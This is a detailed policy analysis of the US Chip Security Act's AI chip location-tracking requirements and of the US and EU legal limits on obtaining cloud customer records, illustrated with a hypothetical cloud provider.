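The bill's chances improved sharply on December 3. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including all three measures in the final defense package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott's was the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, described it as his first public sign of support for the measures.

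As of December 4, Congress had neither released nor passed the package. Eastland's sources said the three bills had undergone "minimal changes" but did not say which version of the Chip Security Act the negotiators had started from. Her description, in which Commerce would require a mechanism for tracking a chip's location or monitoring inventory, fits both the June amendment and the July draft, so it is unclear whether the assessment would still come first or whether reporting failed checks would be mandatory.

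The White House's position is the other uncertainty. In November the administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, The Korea Times reported. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense package. This time the bills have survived the negotiations between the two chambers, when the White House usually lobbies for final changes. If the package failed anyway, supporters would have to reintroduce the bill in January, but they would have a sympathetic House speaker. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to take over, wants "ironclad" measures against China's access to AI technology, Reuters reported (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

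### From locating a chip to checking its work

The May 2025 bill would also have had Commerce study "workload verification methods", a phrase it did not define. The term generally means confirming what a chip is computing, or at least what kind of job it is running. This would go much further than a location check, which might show that a chip is within 500 km of Singapore. A workload check could show that the chip has spent three weeks training a model alongside 4,000 other chips, and a more intrusive version might identify the model.

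The May bill listed workload verification among the methods Commerce would examine as possible "secondary" requirements, but it did not itself require any chip to report its work. If Commerce had found a secondary mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it on exported chips under the bill within two years of finishing the assessment.

The July draft appears to delete the phrase, along with a nearby item on changing how illicitly acquired chips function. The published copy runs deleted and new words together, so the markup alone doesn't confirm the deletions, but neither item is in the June amendment. The secondary requirements also became weaker. Under the June amendment, Commerce "may" impose the enhanced mechanisms it considers appropriate but doesn't have to.

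Commerce could still consider workload verification after the phrase was removed, because the June amendment has it examine "any other method" it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorized use or access. In its first assessment, Commerce must also look for ways to tell whether someone has illegally "accessed" a chip, which could include remote use. But the mandate that follows covers only illegal diversion to a destination of concern. As written, it would require a company to show that its chips were not in China, but not who was using them or for what.

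Losing workload verification probably matters less for enforcing the export rules than it seems. The November threshold depends mostly on who the customer is, and a chip that reported its work would not reveal that, because a shell company's training run looks like any other company's. Workload data would help more with the exclusion for recommender systems, which depends on what the chips are doing. But many cloud providers have promised their customers confidentiality, so requiring them to report workloads to a US agency would give them a strong reason to oppose the whole bill. The defense package would address remote use separately, since the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, according to Eastland.

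### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

CBO published its estimate on May 1, 2026, for the version that the committee approved in March. It expected BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The new employees would finalize regulations, process license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Congress would still have to provide the money.

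CBO's list does not include following up failed location checks, which could easily become the largest job. If a million chips were subject to checks and one in a thousand failed each month, BIS would receive 12,000 alerts a year. Even if the ten new employees did nothing else, each would have 1,200 alerts to resolve, or about five every working day. Some of these would require a visit to a country such as Malaysia rather than a telephone call.

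CBO also found that the bill would impose a "private-sector mandate", a duty that a federal law places on companies. The mandate's cost would be below the threshold of $214 million a year in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, which governs these findings. CBO counted only one duty, so this is not an estimate of what chip tracking would cost the industry. Companies that do not need a license but help produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips would have to give Commerce information on request, and CBO expects them to have that information already.

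CBO left out the cost of the security mechanisms for exporters that need a license, reasoning that exporters have no presumed right to a license, so new conditions on getting one do not count as mandates. It also did not consider whether foreign customers would buy fewer American chips. Including the cost of ping-based checks would probably not have changed CBO's finding, because the earlier estimates, less than $1 million for firmware and up to $12.5 million a year for landmarks, are also far below the threshold. Including lost sales could change the finding, but nobody has published a credible figure for them.

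### The case for the bill

Supporters argue first that the technology exists. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), Autumn Dorsey, a former Heritage Foundation analyst, called delay-based verification one of the most promising solutions and pointed to the demonstration on Nvidia's H100s. The prototype is evidence against the claim that pings are impossible, but without a published error rate it gives little indication of how a mandate would work. In September, CSET concluded that pings were also the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), another account of the MIT Technology Review story.

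The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also emphasizes the bill's flexibility: it does not require a specific technology, and on-site audits could protect data centers with no internet connection. This flexibility would help honest operators whose chips cannot respond to a ping, but it could weaken enforcement, because a smuggler would choose the method that is easiest to deceive. Much would depend on whether Commerce let companies choose their method or assigned one to each.

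Exporters might also benefit, because the June amendment directs Commerce to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries under looser export controls. A data center in Thailand might accept regular checks in return for easier deliveries. But Commerce would not have to change its rules.

Six companies that specialize in tracking shipments of sensitive technology have also backed the bill, arguing in a letter that it would make American chip companies more competitive, according to Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, which relays NBC News. The tracking companies know the practical problems of tracking better than most lobbyists do, but a tracking requirement could also bring them customers.

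A clause in the June amendment prevents the bill from being read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch that disables it remotely, or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. The bill itself would therefore not compel anyone to install a kill switch, but it would not stop Nvidia from adding one voluntarily, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers intact. Supporters sometimes overstate this protection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The same clause also covers location checks that require physical changes to a chip, which would exclude a design like 5G CATS.

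### The case against

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. "Untested" fairly describes pings at large scale, especially against deliberate deception, but not audits and inventories, which companies have used for years. The bill has also allowed those methods since the July draft, so the objection is strongest against a rule that requires pings.

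Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", reflects a worry about security. A ping adds less risk than a kill switch because the chip only signs a random number. Still, faulty firmware could give attackers a way in, and Commerce's register would also be a target because a spy who copied it would learn where the world's large AI data centers are. The bill requires Commerce to examine new vulnerabilities, but not until its second assessment, due two years after enactment.

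A loss of foreign trust is harder to measure. Buyers may not want equipment that helps the US government track them, and some could turn to Chinese chips. The June amendment addresses this with a waiver that would let Commerce suspend any requirement if it found that the security mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with supporting figures.

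Nvidia weakened its side of this argument on November 30, when it required foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. That software sends Nvidia much more than a ping would, including network addresses and utilization. A customer that accepts it has little reason to object to a ping on privacy grounds alone. The customer might still object to who receives the response, since a supplier wants to keep its customers, while a foreign government may not care about them.

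Nvidia has also disputed the need for tracking. Infobae reports that in early October the company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the press was negligible compared with the capacity China already had. That comparison may be right, but detected diversion is a poor measure of total diversion. CNAS estimates that more than 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, which would be hard to call negligible.

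### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately took a different view from the industry association. In a November 12 interview with MIT Technology Review, he said they had worked with him on technical questions and told him the company could implement the bill's measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment, according to Newsroom America, and has not confirmed his account.

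Foster is well placed to follow such a conversation because he is a former particle physicist who designed computer chips, as Reuters noted in 2025. He also sponsors the bill, so he has an obvious interest in showing that its main target can comply. His account omits which chips the representatives meant, how accurate the checks would be and how often they would fail. A company could also comply through audits, so "we can do this" does not necessarily mean that Nvidia could reliably ping every H100 abroad.

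Nvidia's November 30 announcement makes his account more believable, because the company promised that customers could use Fleet Intelligence to verify chip locations for BIS. The industry association could also have been right, since it speaks for many companies, and what is easy for Nvidia might be difficult for a smaller chip designer.

Foster wants to go further than the Act. He told the magazine that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licenses for operating advanced GPUs, with each chip's license verified before the chip could connect. He had described a similar plan to Reuters in 2025, under which regulators would track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. If it became law, BIS might learn that 2,400 chips had gone to Shenzhen, but it could not switch them off.

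The new proposal would greatly increase both the benefits and the risks. A license check at startup would make smuggled chips far less valuable, but a pirated license could let unauthorized chips run, and a broken license server could stop legitimate ones. The present bill does not require a kill switch, but one of its two lead sponsors already plans a system that would prevent unlicensed chips from working. That gives critics some reason to see location checks as a first step toward such a system.

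### What the assessment could settle

If the president signed the June version on December 31, 2026, Commerce's report to Congress would be due on July 29, 2027, its proposed rule on September 27, and the final rule and the mandate by December 31. The May 2025 bill, if signed the same day, would have required location checks six months earlier, by June 29, 2027. The July 2025 draft allowed a full year without requiring an assessment, so an assessment that finishes on time adds no delay compared with that draft.

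The greater risk is that Commerce's report narrows the mandate. Under the June amendment, Commerce must require security mechanisms only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in that report. If the report recommended only company certifications, chips would not have to respond to pings. The mandate is also limited to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. A manufacturer could argue that pings did not qualify, and the missing data from the H100 prototype would make that argument harder to refute.

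Actually delaying the mandate would allow more smuggling. At the rate CNAS estimated for 2024, smugglers would move more than 50,000 chips in six months, although many of those chips would escape a faster mandate too. Chips exported during the delay would also stay outside the mandate until somebody moved or resold them, and a known deadline would give smugglers a reason to order early.

Commerce could answer several practical questions in 210 days. It could use chips already enrolled in Fleet Intelligence to measure how often lawful chips fail a location check in Malaysia or Brazil, how many H100s could take part, and how much staff time each failure takes. A trial of the size described earlier, with 30,000 chips across many data centers, could show whether false alarms are rare enough for BIS to handle. But the amendment requires only consultation, a cost analysis and recommendations, so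 Commerce could meet the deadline without testing any chips, by collecting opinions from the companies and advocates who have been arguing since 2025.

The order of the studies is also odd. Commerce would not have to examine how easily smugglers could defeat the checks, or estimate the cost of doing so on a large scale, until the second assessment, when the mandate would have been in force for about a year. The amendment does not prevent Commerce from doing that work first, and paying a team to attack the leading methods before July 2027 would give it a much better basis for choosing among them.

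## US law on handing cloud records to the government

The Chip Security Act could help the Commerce Department locate a chip, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would still need a cloud provider's account records to learn who has been using it. The Stored Communications Act limits how an American provider can hand over those records. Congress passed that law in 1986, when remote computing often meant renting time on someone else's mainframe, so lawyers have to fit AI clouds into categories that weren't designed for them.

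In a hypothetical case, Larkfield, an American cloud company, rents 1,000 H100 chips at its data center in Johor to Tern, a company in Singapore. Larkfield's fraud team notices that a Malaysian reseller pays Tern's bills and that Tern's rented servers exchange data day and night with a cluster in Shenzhen. The team has read that the same reseller bought 2,400 chips that have since gone missing, and it suspects they are in the Shenzhen cluster. BIS is already investigating the reseller and wants everything Larkfield holds on Tern.

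### Why Larkfield can't just call BIS

Larkfield would probably break the law by reporting Tern to BIS. Section 2702 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, applies to companies that offer communication or "remote computing" services to the public. Remote computing means storage or processing, which reasonably describes renting out chips. Unless an exception applies, such a company may not knowingly give anyone the content of a customer's communications or give a government agency any record about a customer. A provider that serves only its parent company, or perhaps a few hand-picked tenants, could argue that it does not serve "the public", but Larkfield can't because it lets anyone open an account.

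The exceptions for customer records in the same section of the U.S. Code don't help much. Larkfield may disclose records with Tern's consent, but asking for it would warn Tern. A clause in the terms of service might count as consent, though it is unclear how specific it would have to be. Larkfield may also disclose records to protect its own rights or property, which would cover a customer who stole computing time. But Tern pays its bills, and the missing chips never belonged to Larkfield. Larkfield may also disclose records in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but an export violation would rarely qualify.

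The Act limits disclosure to recipients outside government much less. If Larkfield's contracts and other laws allow it, Larkfield may give Tern's records, but not Tern's content, to Nvidia or a private auditor. Nvidia is not Tern's cloud provider, so the Act does not seem to stop Nvidia from passing the records to BIS. This route resembles what privacy advocates call the "data broker loophole", in which agencies buy personal data from commercial sellers.

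An auditor accredited by BIS is a harder case, because a court might treat the auditor as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children this way, although it is a private nonprofit that receives providers' reports of child abuse images. The Act could therefore still restrict a compute provisioning audit that relied on private auditors to keep customers' names from BIS.

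Larkfield can close Tern's account, and it can probably tell BIS about its own chips. A list of the serial numbers, temperatures and error counts of the chips in Johor describes Larkfield's property, but it becomes a record about a customer if Larkfield adds a column showing which machines Tern rented.

### What a subpoena, a court order and a warrant obtain

Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets out what an agency can compel a provider to disclose. BIS would have three main options.

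- An administrative subpoena, which BIS can issue without a judge, obtains basic customer information: name, address, session times, length and types of service, network addresses or other account identifiers, and the means and source of payment.
- A court order obtains other records about the customer. The government must offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.
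- A warrant obtains both records and content. It requires probable cause, which is a higher standard.

The text of the Act also lets an agency obtain some content with a subpoena or court order if it notifies the customer. Relying on that would be risky because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for emails stored with a provider. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says in its legal guide *Privacy* that an ordinary discovery subpoena in a civil case is not enough to obtain content either.

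The next table sorts Larkfield's records into these categories based on the wording of the statute, not on court rulings about AI clouds.

| Larkfield's record | Probable category | What BIS would need | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern's name, address and bank account | Basic customer information | Subpoena | Little |
| Login times and the addresses that Tern logged in from | Basic customer information | Subpoena | Long histories could reveal where employees were |
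| Tern's parent, beneficial owners and declared use | Other customer record | Court order | Export rules may separately require some of this |
| Allocation logs and itemized chip-hours | Other customer record | Court order | BIS could argue that they show session times or types of service |
| Volume of past traffic to Shenzhen | Other customer record | Court order | Watching live traffic requires a different order |
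| Machine telemetry without customer names | Larkfield's own business record | Request or subpoena | BIS might be able to link it to Tern |
| Telemetry from Tern's machines | Other customer record | Court order | Detailed readings could reveal what Tern was computing |
| Tern's code, training data, models and log files | Content | Warrant | Whether every file counts as a stored communication |

The subpoena list leaves out some of the information that matters most under the November rule. With a subpoena, BIS could learn Tern's name and that it rents GPU servers, but not necessarily where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS would probably need a court order to count the servers and see whether they exceeded the threshold of 12 million TPP.

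The legal category of a chip identifier also depends on where Larkfield finds it. The serial numbers in Larkfield's inventory are its own business records. But if Tern's training software wrote the identifiers of the Shenzhen chips into a log file, and Tern stored that file on Larkfield's servers, the file would be content, and BIS would need a warrant to get it. The file would be the best evidence in the case because it could prove that the missing chips were in the cluster.

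Investigators would probably start with the least demanding steps. BIS can first ask Larkfield, without going to a judge, to preserve its existing records. Larkfield must then keep them for 90 days, with one 90-day extension if BIS requests it. BIS can then use a subpoena to confirm that the reseller pays Tern's bills. Together with the 2,400 missing chips, the payments might justify a court order for the traffic and allocation logs, and those logs might support a warrant. BIS does not have to notify Tern when it obtains only records, but Larkfield could tell Tern unless a court forbade it.

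This route works only if there is a criminal investigation. If BIS is only deciding whether to grant Larkfield an export license or impose a civil penalty, it can subpoena the basic information, but the court order is unavailable, and a warrant also requires evidence of a crime. Regular reports on every customer have the same problem, because most customers are not under investigation. The simplest solution under current law may be consent. BIS could make a license for new chips conditional on Larkfield's customers agreeing in advance to disclosure of their allocation logs. This would not cover existing customers who refused to change their contracts.

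### BIS's powers under export law

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS broad powers of its own. *Enforcement*, the section of the U.S. Code that sets out these powers, lets the Commerce Department demand records from anyone subject to the law, issue subpoenas to "any person", inspect and seize controlled goods, and verify shipments after delivery. If Larkfield ignored a subpoena, a federal district court could order it to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

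Larkfield is clearly subject to export law if it shipped its own chips to Johor. BIS's old advice on cloud services makes this less certain if another company imported the chips and Larkfield only rents them out. That uncertainty matters more for BIS's power to inspect records than for its subpoena power, which is not limited to people subject to the law.

Part 762 of the EAR also requires companies to keep export records, generally for five years. Section 762.7 (*Producing and inspecting records*) lets officials ask for any record the EAR require a company to keep. It encourages companies to cooperate voluntarily and allows a subpoena if they don't. BIS also requires people outside the United States to produce the records they must keep. A server distributor can safely answer an informal request, but Larkfield would break section 2702 if it handed over a customer's records in response to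 one.

The conflict is greatest over the customer checks that exporters are expected to keep on file under the November rule. If Larkfield exported its own chips, its file on Tern's owners could be both a required export record and a protected customer record. BIS could argue that the export law is newer and more specific. Larkfield could reply that section 2703 permits disclosure to an agency "only when" the agency uses one of the listed methods, and that Congress did not exempt export records. Courts usually try to give effect to both statutes, which here would mean that Larkfield must keep the file but BIS needs the right subpoena, order or warrant to see it.

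BIS might avoid the problem by getting the information from a supplier. If a server builder collected Tern's name and ownership details before selling chips to Larkfield, BIS could demand the builder's copy, because the builder isn't Tern's cloud provider. This would work only if suppliers collected cloud customers' names, not just screening policies.

Export law requires BIS to withhold the information it receives from the public, even when someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Tern's competitors therefore could not get its records just by asking for them. But BIS must share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls, and may share it with additional agencies case by case. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can also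 request it. Several government offices could end up with records about an honest customer wrongly reported to BIS, even if the public never learned of the report.

### Records that Larkfield keeps abroad

Larkfield may store its allocation logs in Malaysia, beside the machines, but this would not by itself protect the logs from a US order. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. Congress passed the act while the Supreme Court was considering whether Microsoft had to produce emails stored in Ireland, and the Court then dismissed the case as moot.

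If a separate Malaysian subsidiary kept the logs, Larkfield and BIS might argue over whether the American parent controlled them. The CLOUD Act is less useful for getting customer records from an independent foreign provider such as Megaspeed. BIS could get those records under the Act only if a US court had jurisdiction over the company and could enforce its order.

Foreign law may forbid a disclosure that US law requires. Congress acknowledged this in findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, and proposed international agreements as a remedy. Britain and Australia have such agreements. If complying with a demand would break the law of a country with an agreement, the CLOUD Act lets the provider ask a court to modify or cancel the demand, provided the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident. This procedure covers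 only content, so if BIS wanted Tern's allocation logs, Larkfield would have to rely on older case law about conflicts between countries' laws, a less predictable defense.

### Would bulk reporting be an unconstitutional search?

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of a crime usually requires a warrant. Even if Congress changed the Stored Communications Act to allow regular reports on every large customer, a court could find the reports unconstitutional. The ruling would depend partly on whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the records.

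The government's best argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to others. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Tern chose to rent chips from Larkfield, and Larkfield needs to know who pays for them and for how long, so its bills look much like the bank records in *Miller*.

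The Court limited the doctrine for location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that obtaining seven days of a robbery suspect's location records from a phone company was a search, even though the company had collected them for its own business. Investigators had used court orders under section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act, but complying with the Act was not enough to make the search constitutional.

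In June 2026, the Supreme Court extended that protection in *Chatrie v. United States* to two hours of location data stored by Google. The service could locate a phone to within about 20 meters and typically recorded its position every two minutes. The majority declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the data was revealing and users had not shared it in the ordinary sense. It also compared the data to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a technology company stores them.

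For a corporate cloud account, these cases point in different directions:

- *The case for allowing reports.* Bills and allocation logs describe a company's purchases, not a person's visits to a doctor or a friend's home. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Court said that corporations have less claim to privacy than individuals, and that an agency may investigate just to be sure that nobody is breaking the law.
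- *The case for requiring a warrant.* Phone companies' location records were business records too, so that label doesn't decide the matter. An AI company can hardly operate without renting or owning large computers, and its usage may reveal an unannounced model. Bulk reports would also cover thousands of innocent customers, and both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* emphasize the danger of surveillance that can reach everyone.

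A report limited to a customer's name, owners and total computing would probably survive a privacy challenge. Adding login histories would be riskier. If Tern's 30 engineers log in from home, from client offices and while traveling, six months of network addresses could reveal something about each engineer's movements. The addresses are far less precise than the location data in *Chatrie*, but a report doesn't need them to calculate chip-hours.

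Tern may be unable to bring the challenge. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Court said that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Larkfield and its American customers do have such rights, and a bulk rule would include those customers' accounts.

Larkfield could object to handing over its own business records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a local law that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners who refused could be arrested before a neutral decision-maker had a chance to review the demand. The Court did not object to requiring hotels to keep the registers. BIS's usual subpoenas should satisfy *Patel* because Larkfield can contest one in court before facing punishment. A rule that let an inspector demand Larkfield's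 customer logs on the spot would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

The law on scheduled reports is less certain. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal trial court blocked a city law that required home-rental platforms to submit monthly data on their hosts, finding that it probably violated the platforms' Fourth Amendment rights. Larkfield could argue that reporting all its customers twice a year is similar. BIS would rather compare it to *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring banks to report large cash transactions. The reports in *Shultz* covered only a narrow class of transactions above a dollar threshold, so BIS's comparison would be stronger if its rule covered only accounts above a high computing threshold than if it required full logs for every account.

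### Chips have no privacy, but their owners might

The reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* depends on phones accompanying their owners, including to places such as a church or a psychiatrist's office, so it gives little support for treating a chip's location as private information. A timing check that places one of Larkfield's H100s within 80 km of Johor would reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life.

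The owner could still object on other grounds. As *Chatrie* recounts, the Court held in *United States v. Karo* (1984) that police conducted a search when they used a beeper to learn whether an object was inside a private home. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a majority relied on the government's physical trespass in attaching a tracker to a car. An owner might compare compulsory location firmware to the beeper or the tracker. The comparison is imperfect because a data center is not a home, and the manufacturer could install the firmware before selling the chip. An exporter that accepts location checks as a license condition would have an even weaker claim.

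The risk increases when BIS links the chip's location to customer records. BIS can learn little about Tern's employees from a signed reply from chip 4,812, but much more from a log showing which employee started each job on that chip and from which network address. Keeping the chip register separate from login histories would therefore strengthen BIS's legal position without weakening most location checks.

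### Making the records usable in court

If prosecutors charge Tern's director with helping to smuggle the 2,400 chips, they first have to authenticate each record, which means giving the court enough evidence that the record is what they claim. A qualified Larkfield employee can usually certify how the company made and kept its routine bills and allocation logs. The federal rules of evidence also allow certificates for records produced by a reliable electronic process and for exact digital copies. A specialist can calculate a file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, when Larkfield exports the file, then calculate it again later. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the copy since the export.

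But the hash cannot show whether anyone changed the log before Larkfield copied it. Prosecutors would also need to preserve the chain of custody, a record of who handled the evidence and when. They would want to know which Larkfield employees could edit the original logs, whether the servers' clocks were synchronized, and whether technicians had replaced any chips since Tern's rental.

A report written specially for BIS needs more support as evidence than the logs it is based on. The business records exception to the hearsay rule covers documents that a company makes in its regular activities, and may not cover an investigator's calculations for a trial. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not submit certificates of forensic analysis without letting the defendant question the analysts. The person who calculated Tern's FLOP total might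 therefore have to testify, explain the assumed utilization and answer questions about other possible totals.

Some evidence also needs a reliable expert. Under Rule 702, the side that calls the expert must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges have considered whether others can test the method, its known error rate, peer review, and acceptance among specialists. The methods in Tern's case would fare differently:

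| Evidence | Why a judge might trust it | What the defense would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's signed identity check | The cryptography is well understood | Could somebody have extracted the key or repaired the board? |
| A distance limit from signal delay | No signal travels faster than light | Was the landmark genuine, and did the right chip reply? |
| A calculated compute total | The formula is simple | Who chose the utilization value? |
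| A classifier that labels a job as AI training | Researchers have tested similar software | What is its error rate on real customers who try to hide their work? |

The classifier is the weakest of these as trial evidence because its published tests used cooperative jobs, but it could still help investigators. If an alert led to a lawful warrant that produced a log file listing the missing chips, prosecutors could show the jury the log file and leave the classifier out.

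Some enforcement decisions require less proof than this. The formal rules of evidence do not apply in BIS's administrative hearings, where the judge can admit relevant material and decide how much weight to give it. BIS needs even less proof to choose which site to inspect.

Courts do not always exclude records that were obtained improperly. The Stored Communications Act lets an injured customer sue, but it does not provide for excluding evidence obtained by violating only the Act. If Larkfield had illegally volunteered Tern's bills, it might owe damages, but the court could still admit the bills. A constitutional violation can lead to exclusion, though courts may admit evidence that officers obtained by relying in good faith on a warrant, as the trial court did in *Chatrie*.

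### What Congress could borrow from banking

Banks have the legal mechanism that Larkfield lacks. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and its amendments, a bank must report many suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, usually within 30 days of detecting them. It sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and must not tell the customer. Federal law protects the bank from liability to the customer for making the report.

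The U.S. Code protects cloud providers when they comply with a subpoena, order, warrant or other statutory authorization. But no statute authorizes Larkfield to report Tern on its own initiative. The Act contains one comparable exception, for reports of child sexual abuse material, so Congress would have a precedent for requiring cloud companies to report.

A narrower version, modeled on the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, might be enough. That act lets a bank tell the government which account it suspects and the nature of the possible offense, without handing over the full records. If cloud law had the same provision, Larkfield could name Tern and say it suspected a link to missing chips. BIS could then ask Larkfield to preserve the records and use a subpoena or court order to get the rest. This would fix the immediate problem while leaving a judge in control of the more revealing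 records.

A mandatory system would need answers to several further questions:

- *When must a provider report?* A vague duty would encourage it to report almost everyone. Congress could require a report when a large customer hides its owner, or when a payment or network connection links its account to chips that BIS has listed as missing.
- *What goes in the first report?* The customer's name, known owners, payer, approximate computing capacity and the reason for suspicion would let BIS start an inquiry. Code, models and employees' login histories could stay with the provider unless BIS obtained the appropriate order.
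- *Who has protection from lawsuits?* Immunity should cover honest reports that turn out to be wrong. A provider that knowingly invents evidence to harm a customer should not receive it.
- *How can a provider or customer object?* Larkfield would need a chance to challenge an excessive demand before paying a penalty. A wrongly suspected customer would need some way to correct the file, even if investigators could not reveal the report immediately.
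- *How long do the records last?* The present preservation period of up to 180 days is short for a smuggling investigation. A longer period for reported accounts would help without making providers keep every customer's logs for years.

Bank reporting also shows how quickly the number of reports can grow. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Banks have a strong incentive to file when unsure, because they are protected if they report an innocent customer but can be penalized if they miss a guilty one. Cloud providers would have the same incentive. If ten providers like the one in the earlier audit example each reported twice a year, BIS would receive about 4,360 alerts a year, nearly three times the number of end-use checks it conducts.

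Reporting also has to cover providers outside the United States, because Tern could leave Larkfield for a foreign-owned data center elsewhere in Johor that had no duty to report. US banking law partly deals with this problem by letting the Treasury restrict a foreign bank's access to American banks if it considers that bank a serious money-laundering concern. BIS could similarly refuse to license a foreign cloud provider's next delivery of AI chips until the provider agreed to report, as long as the provider's own country allowed it to do so.

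## Collecting the data in Europe, China and Southeast Asia

Suppose Tern, the invented Singapore company from the earlier example, rents its next 1,000 chips from Larkfield's German subsidiary in Frankfurt. BIS would want the same account records, but the subsidiary would also have to obey European law. If the records were in Shanghai, the company holding them would need official approval under Chinese law before giving them to BIS. Malaysia is still drafting its disclosure rules. BIS officials need the host government's consent to inspect a data center there or in any other foreign country.

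### When a record is personal data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers "personal data", meaning any information about an identifiable person. It protects people rather than companies, so it usually doesn't cover Tern's registered name or total chip-hours. It does cover the names of Tern's directors and owners, and each engineer's login history. The GDPR applies even if the engineers aren't European, because the subsidiary keeps the records as part of its business in Frankfurt.

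A network address is harder to classify because it identifies a connection rather than a person. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German government for storing the addresses of people who visited its websites. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Breyer v Germany* (2016) that such an address is personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. Larkfield would rarely need that help because it can match an address to a named login in its own files.

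The court took a similar approach to coded records in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and sent some of the comments, without names, to the auditing firm Deloitte. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no way to identify anyone. But the board still had to tell people about the transfer because it knew who they were. The case concerned the EU institutions' own privacy law, but the GDPR defines personal data in the same words, as Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out.

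Larkfield could therefore replace engineers' names with codes before showing its logs to an auditor. The next table applies the two judgments to Larkfield's records. This application is an interpretation of the law and should not be read as a ruling on AI clouds.

| Record | For Larkfield | For an auditor without the key to the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial numbers, temperatures and identity checks | Not personal | Not personal |
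| Tern's company name and total chip-hours | Usually not personal | Usually not personal |
| Names of directors and beneficial owners | Personal | Personal, because a code would hide what the auditor has to check |
| Engineers' logins and network addresses | Personal | Possibly not personal |
| Chip telemetry linked to the engineer who started the job | Personal | Possibly not personal |

Coding the records reduces the auditor's legal obligations more than Larkfield's. Larkfield holds the key to the codes, so it still needs a lawful reason to share the logs.

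The EU may soon write this approach into the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their version would keep the definition of personal data but add an Article 25a on when coded data counts as personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Critics cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* warn that user IDs and network addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. That could help an independent auditor, but probably not a cloud provider that knows whose IDs they are. The proposal is not yet law, and negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, as Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection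 Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) noted in late November.

### Why a duty under US law is not enough

To send personal data to BIS, the subsidiary would first need a legal basis for using the data, and would then have to satisfy separate rules on sending it outside Europe (Cooley, *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR*).

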